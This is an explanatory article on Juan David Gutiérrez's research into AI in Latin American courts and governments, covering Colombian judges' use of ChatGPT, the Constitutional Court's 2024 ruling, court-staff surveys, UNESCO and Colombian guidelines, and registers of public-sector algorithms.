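# Juan David Gutiérrez on AI in Latin American courts and governments

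## Gutiérrez and the Colombian judges who quoted ChatGPT

Juan David Gutiérrez is a public policy scholar in Bogotá who studies how courts and governments use artificial intelligence (AI). A biographical note by the University of Haifa lists a law degree from Javeriana University in Colombia, a master's degree in law from Bologna and Rotterdam, and an Oxford doctorate in public policy. He then taught competition law and ran the Latin American chapter of ASCOLA, an association of competition law scholars. According to *Juan David Gutierréz*, a profile by St Antony's, his Oxford college, he is now an associate professor at the School of Government of the Universidad de los Andes, where he directs a master's programme in law, technology and digital society and leads a project on the algorithms that public bodies use. He also advises UNESCO and other United Nations agencies on AI governance.

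Press reports of February 2023 still placed him at the Universidad del Rosario, also in Bogotá. He seems to have moved to Los Andes later that year. The annexes to *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), in which Colombia's Constitutional Court examined a judge's use of ChatGPT, summarize a submission that the School of Government at Los Andes sent in reply to an order of 22 August 2023. He probably wrote the submission, since whole passages of it reappear in a statement he signed in January 2024.

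He became widely known for criticising two Colombian judges who, within two weeks of each other, copied answers from ChatGPT into their decisions. One of the cases was a tutela, a court action that lets anyone in Colombia seek quick protection of a fundamental right against a public authority or, in some situations, a private company. People can file one themselves, without much formality. The losing side may appeal, and every file then goes to the Constitutional Court, the country's highest court on fundamental rights, which selects a few for review. Disputes with health insurers produce thousands of tutela rulings a year.

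ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that writes an answer to a prompt. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the Constitutional Court that the model is trained by predicting each next word in a vast number of sentences. Its predictions are random at first and improve with practice. Further training then steers it towards answers that people find useful. When a user types a question, the model builds its reply from words that are likely to follow. The free version available in January 2023, ChatGPT 3.5, did not look anything up. Engineers at Los Andes told the Court that its answers were based on patterns in the training text, not on a database of facts. As a result, an LLM can hallucinate, which means that it presents false content as fact, such as a court ruling that does not exist. Hallucinations read as fluently as true statements. OpenAI told the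 Court that users should check the output, and that its terms forbade them to treat ChatGPT as their only source of legal advice.

### The two decisions

The tutela came from a mother in Cartagena who was raising a son with autism in extreme poverty. The boy needed psychological, occupational and speech therapy. In August 2022 she asked their health insurer to waive its fees for his care and to pay for transport, which he needed because he often refused to walk. When the insurer did not act, she went to court. A municipal judge ruled in her favor on 7 December 2022, and the insurer appealed to Judge Juan Manuel Padilla.

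Padilla's ruling is dated 30 January 2023 (Gutiérrez gives the 31st, when it became public). Padilla set out the facts, listed the relevant articles of the Constitution and relied on a 2016 Constitutional Court ruling about another autistic child, whose insurer had charged similar fees and refused similar transport. He found that the insurer had not disproved the mother's lack of money and concluded that the fees kept the boy from care. Then he cited a 2022 law on information technology in court proceedings and announced that he would use AI to "extend the arguments" of the decision. He had asked ChatGPT whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for his therapies, whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health services, and whether the Constitutional Court has decided favourably in similar cases. ChatGPT began three of its replies with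 yes and in the other wrote that a judge would probably grant the tutela. The questions and answers filled two of the ruling's seven pages.

On 10 February Magistrate María Victoria Quiñones, of the Administrative Tribunal of Magdalena, issued an order in a contractor's claim involving the National Police. The parties had agreed to hold a hearing in the metaverse, a virtual room where people appear as animated figures called avatars. Quiñones asked ChatGPT what an avatar is, how best to verify the identity of people who join a virtual hearing, and how to verify an avatar. The hearing took place on 15 February on a platform owned by Meta and was broadcast live on YouTube. Levy Daniel (2023), in *The Technosolutionism Trap*, doubted that the metaverse was needed, because an ordinary video call would have worked with less equipment and given a private company less personal data. Quiñones had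 justified the format as useful for people in different places, but had not said where these parties were.

Some of Padilla's reasons for using ChatGPT are good. He testified before the Constitutional Court that Colombian public bodies repeatedly violate the same rights, and that a chatbot could speed up the rulings that remedy this. He had in mind recurrent matters on which the case law is settled. In a radio interview he said that a clerk could have supplied the same text, and nobody thinks that a judge abdicates by working from a clerk's draft. He included his questions and ChatGPT's answers in the ruling. He also testified that he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT, that he had verified its answers, and that the responsibility remained his. He had already introduced technology to his court during the pandemic, when he set up a virtual counter for its users. The Superior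 Council of the Judiciary, which governs and administers Colombia's courts, later adopted the idea.

Another point in his favour is that colleagues who saw Padilla criticised might well have learned to use ChatGPT without disclosing it. Padilla himself stopped using it after the criticism. Two Colombian civil society groups, Fundación Karisma and El Veinte, warned the Court that an outright ban would also push judges to hide their use.

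### Three objections and four standards

Gutiérrez did not ask for a ban either. In *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts*, an essay of 23 February 2023 for the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, he granted that both judges had been open about using the tool and had put its text in quotation marks. But he objected that they treated ChatGPT as an oracle, a source that needs no verification. He gave three reasons why this should worry people beyond Colombia.

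Gutiérrez argued that judges should not rely on unreliable, poorly tested tools when a ruling affects human rights, especially when safer ones are available. He quoted the head of OpenAI, who said in December 2022 that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important at that time. Gutiérrez added that this unreliability was structural and unlikely to go away soon.

The reply that delay also harms people, which is why the tutela exists, has little force in this case because the insurer had already waived the fees after the first ruling, so the boy was not waiting for Padilla's decision. A better reply is that the danger here was small, because a close precedent supported the same result and the Constitutional Court later upheld it and widened the order on transport. Gutiérrez's argument is strongest as a comparison between tools. A judge who wants to know what the Constitutional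 Court has held can search its rulings, and in January 2023 that was plainly safer than asking ChatGPT 3.5. The comparison applies only to that version, so anyone who wants to use the argument against a later tool has to test that tool.

Gutiérrez also objected that nobody could see whether Padilla had checked the answers. Padilla had written that he corroborated the material before using it, but Gutiérrez found no evidence of this in the text. So he asked ChatGPT the same four questions himself and got slightly different answers. When he asked for examples of case law, ChatGPT gave made-up facts and reasoning for one Constitutional Court ruling and cited another that did not exist.

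The test shows that ChatGPT could produce false rulings, but it did so in reply to a request that Padilla never made. The precedent in his own ruling is real, and he found it by an ordinary search. His ruling does, however, contain an error of the kind Gutiérrez feared. ChatGPT had traced the fee exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, the national development plan for 2014 to 2018. Gutiérrez noticed that this law had little to do with the case, and the Constitutional Court confirmed that the exemption comes from elsewhere. Padilla told the Court that ChatGPT's answers had matched its case law. They did match on the outcome, but he either did not check the legal citation or missed the error.

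The Court also repeated the experiment on 8 March 2024, when three members of a magistrate's staff put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT. One gave no context and got a general answer that such rules vary by country. Another wrote as a Colombian labour judge and the third as a Colombian law student, and their answers named different Colombian laws. When Padilla had asked whether an autistic child is exempt, ChatGPT had answered with an unqualified yes, but none of the three got that answer. More than a year had passed, so changes to the product may explain part of the difference, but answers that change with how users describe themselves are still a poor authority on the law.

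Gutiérrez's remaining objection is about time. Padilla wanted to speed up the writing of rulings, but Gutiérrez replied that if an LLM's output often contains false statements, checking it takes a judge so long that no time is saved. The Court also feared that searching first and verifying afterwards might leave judges with more work than before. Neither Gutiérrez nor the Court measured this, so the argument is about what is likely.

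The objection also has limits. A chatbot saves time whenever prompting, checking and correcting take less time than writing the passage unaided. This is often true when the judge already has what she needs to check the output, as with a summary of a document she has just read, a grammar correction or a standard summons. It can also be true in legal research if the tool links to each ruling it relies on, because a reader can spot a dead link within seconds. The objection fails in these cases, but it holds for Padilla, who asked an open legal question of a tool that gave no checkable source. Even an experienced judge in a settled field can miss errors, as Padilla did when the wrong law went into his ruling. Gutiérrez called this risk automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation too readily.

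Padilla's claim that he had already decided the case on traditional grounds is hard to reconcile with his claim that ChatGPT made the drafting more efficient. If his reasons were already complete, adding two pages from ChatGPT could only lengthen the ruling. Those pages saved drafting time only if they replaced reasons he would otherwise have had to write himself.

From these objections Gutiérrez drew four standards for judges, clerks and lawyers:

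- Informed use: the user understands how the tool works, knows its limits and risks, and makes sure that it suits the task.
- Transparent use: the user is open about the tool in the proceedings.
- Ethical use: the user marks clearly which passages come from AI.
- Responsible use: the user checks the output rigorously against reliable sources and reports having done so.

By this measure Padilla did well on transparency and on the narrow duty that Gutiérrez calls ethical, but fell short on informed and responsible use. The best evidence that his use was not well informed is his statement to a radio station that ChatGPT chooses the best texts on the internet and compiles them. ChatGPT is an LLM, which predicts words rather than selecting and compiling texts. This also weakens the comparison with a clerk, who can show the judge where a sentence came from. Gutiérrez concluded that courts need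 digital literacy, by which he means knowing how a tool works, what it gets wrong and when it suits the task.

### The Constitutional Court's answer

A selection panel of the Constitutional Court declined the case in April 2023, and the Court took it up in June only after two of its own magistrates and the national ombudsman's office insisted. It then collected opinions from universities, ministries, associations of judges and OpenAI. Gutiérrez contributed a statement in January 2024, written with the legal scholar Lorena Flórez Rojas, which is in the annexes to the ruling. They thought that LLMs could support drafting, but that the harms might far exceed the benefits if the courts used tools built for other purposes. They advised against freely available chatbots, naming ChatGPT, Bard, Bing, Llama and Claude, and asked for training and for the same informed, transparent, ethical and responsible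 use that Gutiérrez had described a year earlier. They also mentioned the guidelines for courts that Los Andes was then drafting for UNESCO.

On 2 August 2024, a chamber of three magistrates found that Padilla had not violated due process, in particular the guarantee that a competent human judge decides each case. In his ruling, Padilla had set out his thesis, the law, the precedent and the solution, in that order, before turning to ChatGPT. The chamber concluded that the chatbot had not replaced the judge, so the ruling was valid.

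The magistrates nevertheless called his use of the tool improper. They found that he had respected privacy, since he typed in no personal data about the child, but had not fully met the principles of transparency and responsibility. They said that copying out questions and answers was not enough for transparency, because the answers depend on the context the user supplies, and that a judge should also explain how the tool works, its limits and why the case calls for it. On responsibility, they pointed to the wrong law and to his questions, which aimed at resolving the case. They held that a judge may not ask a general chatbot how to decide, but may ask it for descriptive information, such as what autism is, if he treats the reply as risky and verifies it.

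The Court agreed with most of what Gutiérrez had written but rejected one claim that mattered a good deal to him. In the Verfassungsblog essay he had called ChatGPT's answers "not incidental but determinant" for both decisions, because they made up about 29 per cent of Padilla's text and the four questions covered the legal core of the case. These facts show how prominent the answers were and what Padilla wanted to know, but not that he would have decided otherwise without them. Even with the two pages of answers removed, the ruling rests on a close precedent and on a claim of poverty that the insurer never disproved, and it confirms what another judge had decided without a chatbot. Gutiérrez acknowledged that Padilla had cited a very similar case and that the answers were not the only legal basis.

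The Court's evidence is weaker than its confidence suggests. Judges do not always write down their reasons in the order they thought of them, and Padilla could have consulted ChatGPT before he started writing. He testified that he did not, but he was defending his conduct after months of public criticism. The Court could establish that the human reasons in the ruling were sufficient by themselves, which was all it needed for its purpose. It was right about that, and "determinant" is too strong a word for the Cartagena case. Gutiérrez would have had a stronger argument if he had claimed that a judge who asked the same four questions without having found the precedent would have let the chatbot decide.

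The word fits Quiñones somewhat better. She wrote that her court would rely on ChatGPT to understand the metaverse and run the hearing, and its answers were relevant to how she would make sure the right people attended. But the answers concerned procedure, as Gutiérrez noted, and the Court was not reviewing her order in 2024.

The magistrates also laid down twelve principles for the future, which apply not only to the parties but to everyone in the judiciary who uses AI tools. They had already judged Padilla by three of them: transparency, responsibility and privacy. The other nine are non-substitution of human reasoning, serious verification, prevention of risks, equality, human control, ethical regulation, respect for good practices and collective standards, continuous monitoring, and suitability. Gutiérrez's four standards all have a counterpart among the twelve. Informed use, for instance,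 is covered by responsibility, which includes a duty to have training and to understand the tool's effects. The magistrates may not have taken these standards from him, since several other participants had asked for much the same. They only partly followed his advice against free chatbots. Judges may use AI for administration, document management, support in their work, and correcting and summarising text, as long as they interpret the facts, weigh the evidence and decide for themselves.

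The Constitutional Court ordered the Superior Council of the Judiciary to publish a guide on generative AI in the courts within four months, send the ruling to every court in the country and continue training staff through its judicial school. It also urged the Council to find out in which cases judges had used AI. In August 2023, seven months after Padilla's ruling had been national news, the Council had told the Court that it had no guidelines, had given no training and knew of no Colombian court that used such tools. By January 2024 it reported isolated uses, without figures. The Council issued its guidelines before the end of 2024. Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed court staff between February and July 2024 and reported figures in *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*.

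## Surveys of court staff and rules for AI in courts

Gutiérrez proposes to reduce careless use of chatbots by training court staff and giving them rules. His proposal assumes that people misuse these tools because they don't understand them, and that they will behave differently once they do. In February 2023 his evidence was two Colombian court decisions, and surveys have since added much more.

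At the end of 2023, UNESCO surveyed its worldwide network of judges, court staff, prosecutors, lawyers and legal researchers, and Gutiérrez wrote the report. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that 44 per cent of the 563 respondents, who came from 96 countries, had used AI at work, half of them only once or about once a month. Only 9 per cent said that their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training, according to *Draft UNESCO Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts* (Gutiérrez, 2024). The sample cannot represent the world's courts, because it averaged six people per country, all from UNESCO's network. People in touch with UNESCO are probably more likely than most to work where some guidance exists, so the share across all courts may be even lower than 9 per cent.

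The Colombian surveys are much larger. In the first half of 2024, Los Andes and the judicial school of the Superior Council of the Judiciary taught a 50-hour online course on AI for court staff. About 1,400 people volunteered, almost 4 per cent of the judiciary. Gutiérrez and David Stiven Peralta, a research assistant at Los Andes, surveyed 1,391 of them at the start and 824 at the end. In July the Council sent its own questionnaire to all court staff, and 3,152 replied, a little over 8 per cent. Of these, 29 per cent had used AI to make their work easier or faster, compared with 34 per cent of those starting the course. The Council's figure is probably closer to the true rate for the whole judiciary, though people who use AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

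### What changed during the course

The table gives the main shares that Gutiérrez and Peralta report from the two course surveys. The numbers in brackets are approximate headcounts calculated from those shares.

| | Start (1,391 people) | End (824 people) |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderately familiar with AI | 37% (516) | 85% (703) |
| Uses generative AI at work | 26% (367) | 44% (361) |
| Uses some form of AI at work every day | 5% (75) | 17% (141) |
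| Sees possible harm in using chatbots for legal work | 77% (1,068) | 89% (733) |
| Wants binding rules for court staff | 75% (1,049) | 88% (725) |

About 367 people reported using generative AI at the start of the course and about 361 at the end. The share of users rose because fewer people answered the second survey. If nearly everyone who left was a non-user, the course may not have led anyone to start using generative AI. That is an extreme assumption, and the two groups were similar in age and sex, but the forms carried no identifier, so nobody can match a person's first answers to their last. The same doubt applies to the increases in awareness of risk and demand for rules. It applies less to familiarity and daily use, which more people reported at the end than at the start, so dropout cannot explain the whole rise.

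Even if the change was real, the course may not have caused it. Chatbot use was spreading anyway at the time, and there was no comparison group of staff who had not taken the course. The participants had also volunteered, so they were probably more curious about AI than their colleagues and might have started using it anyway. Gutiérrez and Peralta acknowledge all this and recommend experiments. A simple one would be to randomly choose half the volunteers to take the course six months later than the rest, and compare the two halves in the meantime.

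Another difficulty is that the participants rated themselves, and a person can feel familiar with AI but lack the digital literacy Gutiérrez has in mind.

The answers about checking have the same weakness. Only 4 per cent of chatbot users at the start, and 1 per cent at the end, said that they used the output without verifying or correcting it. The share who said that they verified and corrected it first rose from 43 to 54 per cent. But Padilla, the Cartagena judge, also said that he had verified ChatGPT's answers, and the wrong law stayed in his ruling. The remaining users, 53 per cent at the start and 45 per cent at the end, said that they used the output to understand the subject and then wrote their own text, an answer that does not include checking. Gutiérrez and Peralta group them with those who verify. Yet if a clerk learns a false rule from a chatbot and restates it in her own words,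 the error is harder to find, because no quotation marks show where it came from.

### Case law and free chatbots

How people used chatbots is more worrying than how many used them. In the course surveys, 59 per cent of those who described their uses searched for case law, the most common purpose, and about half searched for legislation. In the Council's survey, 48 per cent looked up legal information. Brazil's National Council of Justice found much lower figures in 2024, when 15 per cent of magistrates and 11 per cent of other staff reported case-law searches. Differences between the questionnaires may explain part of the gap. Brazil's courts also have at least 26 AI tools of their own, so people working there may have less reason to ask ChatGPT.

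Of the common uses, searching for case law is the most exposed to hallucination. A clerk can check a summary against the ruling in front of her, but when she asks which ruling settles a point, she does not already know the answer. An LLM that lacks the answer can still produce a citation in the right format, such as the letter T, a number and a year. Looking up the number quickly exposes an invented ruling, but it takes longer to notice that a real source does not contain what the chatbot attributes to it. One participant told the researchers that a chatbot had cited a legal provision and described its content, but the text in the code was different. The participant stopped using chatbots for work.

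Some of the 59 per cent presumably use a chatbot to find a ruling and then read it in an official database. But about one in six users also relied on chatbots to check whether information was accurate, and asking the same kind of tool again is a poor substitute for opening the source.

The course had stressed these limits, and most participants said they knew that the output could be wrong, but the share using AI to search for case law did not fall. Gutiérrez and Peralta conclude that the judiciary needs technical measures and rules as well as training. The result counts against the simplest version of Gutiérrez's own remedy, which is training alone. The training can still be useful, because someone who has learned to check the output may do less harm while searching in the same way.

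Among people who used AI at work, 79 per cent relied on free chatbots at the start of the course and 85 per cent at the end. The terms of most free chatbots let the company use what people type to train later models, and some let it share the text with others, so a clerk who pastes in a case file loses control of it. Training can teach her about this risk but cannot give her a safer tool. When the course ended, 61 per cent named access to AI systems as an obstacle, and half named the internet connection. In the Council's survey, only 42 per cent used free versions, while 31 per cent had a licence from the judiciary, which was then distributing a limited number of licences for Microsoft's Copilot.

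In the Council's survey, 92 per cent of respondents thought that the Council should adopt guidelines. Gutiérrez and Peralta take this as evidence against two common beliefs, that regulation means prohibition and that it prevents innovation. The result does show that many court staff do not see regulation that way. But it is easy to support rules that have not been written yet, and the surveys could not measure whether staff would accept the ones the Council adopted five months later.

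### The UNESCO guidelines

Gutiérrez had meanwhile written the first draft of guidelines for courts worldwide. He and the Mexican lawyer Agneris Sampieri had already trained judges from 18 Latin American countries in November 2023, according to GCED Clearinghouse. Experts, including judges from Senegal and Spain and a consultant to Colombia's Superior Council, commented on the draft in two rounds. UNESCO (2024) announced the public consultation on 2 August, the day the Constitutional Court decided Padilla's case.

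The consultation draft has thirteen principles: human rights, proportionality, safety, information security, informed use, transparent use, accountability, explainability, accuracy, human oversight, human-centred design, responsibility, and consultation with the people affected. Three of the standards Gutiérrez proposed in 2023 appear among them under nearly the same names. The duty to mark passages written by AI appears later, in the advice to individual judges.

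The thirteen principles are so general that a judge could agree with all of them and still not know whether to ask ChatGPT for a precedent. The practical advice comes in two sets, one for the institutions that run courts and one for the people who work in them.

Institutions should assess a system's likely effects on rights before they adopt it, consult those affected, and make sure the supplier will allow audits. They should publish which systems they use and how they use them, suspend systems that seem defective, train their staff and write their own rules. They should also prohibit or restrict generative tools whose suppliers train on users' prompts, and ban AI from issuing binding decisions on its own.

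Individuals should learn what a tool can do, keep personal data out of external chatbots, name the tool and version they used, check every output against reliable sources, and give the parties a chance to contest decisions made with AI support. Gutiérrez says AI can help a judge locate legal material that she already knows and can assess, but is a poor way to find material she cannot assess herself. He calls general-purpose commercial LLMs unreliable as sources and unsuitable for legal analysis. Searching for case law was nonetheless the most common use among participants in the Colombian course who described what they did with chatbots.

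The division makes sense because a municipal judge can check a citation but cannot audit a language model. However, the draft does not always follow it. If a court has not assessed its tools, the judge is supposed to choose ones that the supplier or outside experts have tested, preferably for their effects on human rights. Few judges would know where to find such a test, and if only 9 per cent have had guidance or training from their organisation, most probably have to make this choice themselves.

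UNESCO planned to publish the final text in November 2024, but the *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) came out on 3 December 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, they contain fifteen principles, two more than the draft, and again include recommendations for both organisations and individual judges. An article from the Colombian outlet Impacto TIC, which Cuba's communications ministry, Mincom, republished, names Gutiérrez as the principal author and says that contributions came from 41 countries. By its account, the text published after the consultation keeps the draft's central advice to assess impacts before adoption and keep personal data out of commercial chatbots, as well as its warning that LLMs are unreliable for deep legal analysis.

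The guidelines are not binding. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as a reference for national and local rules, which some courts have started to write. Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* reports that Paraguay's Supreme Court adopted a regulation with UNESCO's help that limits AI to a supporting role and requires disclosure when it influences a proceeding. A United Nations report on AI in judicial systems recommends that judges not only gain AI literacy but also have the power to consult technologists, lawyers and the public about which systems, if any, courts should adopt.

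### Colombia's binding rules

Colombia already had its own rules by then. The Superior Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), dated 16 December, carries out the Constitutional Court's order in Padilla's case. The Council had formed an alliance with UNESCO in October and drew on its draft. The Agreement binds all judges and court employees. It is only guidance for lawyers, although 87 per cent of those who finished the course wanted binding rules for lawyers too.

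The Agreement sorts permitted uses by the care they need:

- Administrative tasks, such as letters, agendas, translation and grammar, carry the fewest conditions.
- Searching for legal sources, summarising case law, transcribing hearings, drafting procedural orders and suggesting arguments require a detailed review of the result.
- Simulating the outcome of a specific case, summarising testimony, and helping with the reasons for a ruling or with decisions on standardised, recurring legal problems require special attention to transparency, responsibility and privacy.

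For any other purpose, staff may use generative AI only if the Council has provided or approved the tool. They must also first consider whether a safer or more reliable tool would do the job. Gutiérrez made the same point in his best argument against Padilla.

The Agreement tells staff to avoid the free versions of general chatbots and not to enter personal or confidential data into tools that share it or train on it. Staff may not use AI to weigh evidence, examine facts, make value judgements or solve legal problems. They also may not base a decision exclusively on its answers or present its text as their own.

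The Council is more permissive about research than Gutiérrez's draft. It lets staff search for case law with AI if they review the results closely, though its rule also covers specialised legal search engines, while his warning concerns only general-purpose LLMs. The Council is also more open than one might expect to Padilla's idea of speeding up recurring cases, since it allows AI to help with decisions in them. It is less clear how a tool can help with such a decision without helping to solve a legal problem. The Council presumably means that the judge must solve the problem, as the Constitutional Court had held, but the text does not give clerks who draft tutela rulings a clear boundary.

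Another clause may forbid more than the Council intended. For legal research and the more sensitive uses, staff must avoid a tool if they cannot find out where its training data came from, how it processes that data or how it works. Gutiérrez and Peralta point out that most developers keep their training data secret. Read strictly, the clause rules out most commercial LLMs for this work, perhaps including Copilot, which the judiciary has since licensed for all its staff.

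The disclosure rule is the most demanding part. Staff must report their use of generative AI, and where it affects a substantive decision the file must show:

- the tool, the model and the company that provides it;
- the date of use;
- that the user read and accepted the terms;
- the purpose, the manner of use and the prompts;
- which passages the tool produced, set apart by quotation marks, bold type or similar means.

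Padilla's ruling would have met only some of these requirements, although he printed his questions and the answers in full. Gutiérrez and Peralta note that staff still disagree about what they must declare, when and where. The rule seems to require at least a brief notice even from someone who asks a chatbot to correct her commas. If she finds that absurd, she may stop reporting altogether. Nobody is likely to find out, because no tool reliably detects AI text and a judge cannot tell whether a clerk's draft contains any. The Agreement sets no penalty of its own. The rule would be easier to follow if it exempted spelling and grammar corrections and still required the full record for any use that concerns the reasons for a decision.

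Better tools may do more than the disclosure rule to reduce bad citations. In late 2024 the Constitutional Court launched an AI search tool for its case law. A clerk who can find the right ruling there has little reason to ask a chatbot. All three Colombian surveys predate the Agreement, so they cannot show whether people have followed it. None of them examined rulings. Counting false citations in a sample of decisions from before and after December 2024 would be a better test than another questionnaire.

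### Has the technology overtaken the warning?

How strict the rules should be depends on how often the tools are wrong. In February 2023 Gutiérrez called the unreliability of LLMs structural and did not expect it to go away soon. Evidence from the next two years supported him. Gutiérrez and Peralta cite Dahl and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, answered more than half of their questions on United States law incorrectly. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found errors in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from commercial legal research tools, even though these tools retrieve documents before writing an answer, a method meant to prevent hallucination.

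Arévalo-Robles and Castellanos-Cortés (2024) tested two versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Pro on Colombian law with more than 270 multiple-choice questions that a Colombian university uses to prepare its law students for examinations. The models answered between 43 and 70 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the field of law. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than a judge's question, because the right answer is among the options.

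Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures don't measure how often current chatbots invent tutela rulings.

The word "structural" is harder to defend than the forecast. The research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested erred less often than GPT-4 had in the earlier study. The two studies are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that errors depend partly on how developers build a tool. If developers can keep reducing errors, a blanket warning against LLMs in legal research will become outdated.

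The Council could test each new version of a tool on Colombian case law before giving it to staff, rather than wait for outside researchers to do so.

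## Counting the algorithms that Latin American governments use

People learned that Judge Padilla had used ChatGPT because he printed its answers in his ruling. Most government software leaves no such evidence of its use, so a charity that loses a public contract may never find out that a program ranked its bid. Gutiérrez argues that citizens cannot hold a government accountable for algorithms they do not know about, and that states should therefore publish registers of the ones they use. Few states do this thoroughly, so he and his colleagues have been compiling their own.

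He developed the argument with Michelle Castellanos-Sánchez, then a researcher at the Universidad del Rosario, in *Transparencia algorítmica y Estado Abierto en Colombia* (2023). They study automated decision systems, meaning software that helps officials make government decisions or makes them by itself, for example by assigning appointments for a public service. The term includes software that does not use AI.

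Algorithmic transparency has two parts, access and explanation. Access means the public can obtain the key facts about a system and outside experts can inspect it. Explanation means people can learn, in plain language, when, how and why the system makes decisions. A government can provide one without the other. Publishing thousands of lines of code gives programmers access but leaves most citizens without an explanation. If the government only tells an applicant why she scored badly, nobody can check whether the program treats other applicants the same way.

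Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez list 61 things that a government could disclose about a system, from its design to its evaluation. They include what it cost, whether officials considered a solution without technology, how often it makes mistakes and whether staff can overrule it. Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez prefer what the American legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman call meaningful transparency, which is enough knowledge to approve or disapprove of how an algorithm performs. They do not demand all 61 items every time, but they would ask for more information where a system carries more risk.

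### How the project builds its databases

Gutiérrez directs Systems of Public Algorithms, which the School of Government at Los Andes launched on 18 March 2025. Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) describe its databases in *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0*. One covers AI systems in the public sectors of Latin America and the Caribbean, another covers automated decision systems in Colombia, and a third collects AI regulation.

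The regional database includes AI systems that public bodies and state companies have piloted, adopted, suspended or abandoned, at any level and in any branch of government. The Colombian database also includes robotic process automation, which is software that follows fixed rules to carry out repetitive steps. Such software, including many chatbots, makes up 37 per cent of Colombia's active systems.

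The researchers look for systems across the region by searching the websites of public bodies, existing registers, company reports, the press, and publications by academics, civil society groups and international organisations. Of the systems they found, 38 per cent were in no other register. For Colombia, they also send information requests to public bodies, use replies that the National Planning Department obtained, and observe some systems directly. They record 25 variables for each regional system and 59 for each Colombian one, such as its status and function, the body responsible for it, and whether it uses personal data.

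PretorIA, a tool of Colombia's Constitutional Court, reads the rulings in the tutela files that reach the Court, labels them by features the Court has defined, lets staff search them and produces statistics. Magistrates still choose which cases to review, so the tool supports that decision but doesn't make it. Court staff use PretorIA rather than the public, and it handles personal data because tutela files contain many medical histories.

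A reader still can't tell from this whether PretorIA affects which cases the Court takes. If it fails to label a ruling about, say, a child refused transport to therapy, staff who search by label will not see the file. How much that matters depends on how often the tool misses such features and whether anyone reads the unlabelled files. The list of 61 includes error rates and human monitoring, but these are harder to find than a tool's name and purpose.

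### Does Colombia really use the most AI?

By mid-2025 the regional database listed 772 AI systems in 25 countries and territories. Colombia had 259, Brazil 122 and Mexico 109, together 63 per cent of the total. Across the region, 544 systems were in operation and 97 were pilots. Of the 730 that had not been suspended or abandoned, 41 per cent helped to enforce the law, a category that includes inspections, and only 2 per cent helped to decide on benefits or rights.

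The totals have since grown. In the February presentation *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados*, Gutiérrez (2026) counted 929 systems whose status he knew, 721 of them in operation. Public safety accounted for 163 of these and justice for 131. The newest totals are from March 2026, when Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos reported more than 1,000 AI systems in 27 countries and more than 400 automated decision systems in Colombia in a notice for the project's first anniversary. The increase does not measure how fast governments are adopting AI, because the researchers also add older systems when they discover them.

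Peru shows how much the counts depend on the search. The database listed 26 Peruvian systems in its first version, in March 2025, and 39 two months later, thanks to leads from two colleagues in Peru. Peruvian agencies are very unlikely to have increased their use of AI by half in that time. Colombia's figure must likewise owe a lot to the team in Bogotá, which can send information requests to Colombian agencies and has been mapping their systems since at least 2023.

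Gutiérrez and colleagues do not claim that their ranking measures use. They write that a low count may reflect a lack of public information, and that the leading countries are also those where universities, civil society groups or public bodies had already built registers. They add that a high count can be a sign of poor coordination. Argentina's national government has one chatbot, Tina, which handles more than 446 procedures for 55 agencies, while Colombia's national public bodies have 24 chatbots. Colombia's count is far higher, but Argentines may well be able to do more with Tina than Colombians can with any one of the 24.

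The figures are better read as minimums, so they do not show that Colombia uses AI more widely than Brazil, which has about four times as many people. Even Colombia's count is probably too low. In a 2021 government questionnaire, 233 Colombian public bodies reported using AI or robotic process automation, but four years later the researchers had found active systems in only 166. Some of the 233 may have exaggerated or since dropped their tools, but the database is probably incomplete.

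A fairer comparison would send the same information request to the same kinds of agency in every country, such as the tax authority, the health ministry and the highest court. The replies would still depend on how open each government is, but not on where the researchers live.

### What the public can find out

The Colombian database is more useful for showing what agencies leave out. In mid-2025 it listed 400 automated decision systems, 355 of them active. Of the active systems, 69 per cent handle personal data, but the researchers found the source of funding for only 13 per cent, a contract on the public procurement platforms for 14 per cent, results for 23 per cent and the amount invested for 28 per cent.

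Some of these gaps may have innocent explanations. An agency that builds a tool with its own staff, for example, may have no contract to publish. The figure for results counts only what the agencies published themselves, and adding results from developers and other outsiders brings it to about 29 per cent. Citizens still cannot find out whether the other 252 systems work, and it is hard to think of a good reason to keep that secret in most cases.

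BETTO shows why results matter. Colombia's family welfare institute introduced this tool in 2020 to rank organisations seeking contracts for early childhood services. In 2021, associations of community mothers, women who look after young children in their neighbourhoods, protested that the tool was pushing out experienced local groups and that nobody could see how it worked. In La Guajira, BETTO ranked one association first, but the institute gave the contract to a foundation ranked fourth, saying the association lacked the required experience. In November 2023 the institute announced that it had stopped using BETTO. An internal audit had found that people could frequently alter the system, so its choices did not match the quality criteria.

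Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez think the protests probably helped bring about the audit. If so, the case supports their view that public scrutiny can make an agency answer for its software. But the mothers already knew that BETTO existed, so they would have learned little from a register entry with its name and purpose. The source code alone would not have shown them how people were altering the system, so they needed the audit two years earlier than it took place.

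### The case against full disclosure

Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez accept that some risks can limit what a government discloses about its algorithms. Attackers can search published code for flaws, and companies that sell software to the state may lose trade secrets. People who know how a program scores them may change their behaviour to beat it, which would defeat a system that picks tax returns for inspection. They add that outsiders may not understand what an agency publishes, that systems keep changing and that disclosure costs money. Their answer is meaningful transparency, which lets a government withhold some details as long as the public can still judge the system.

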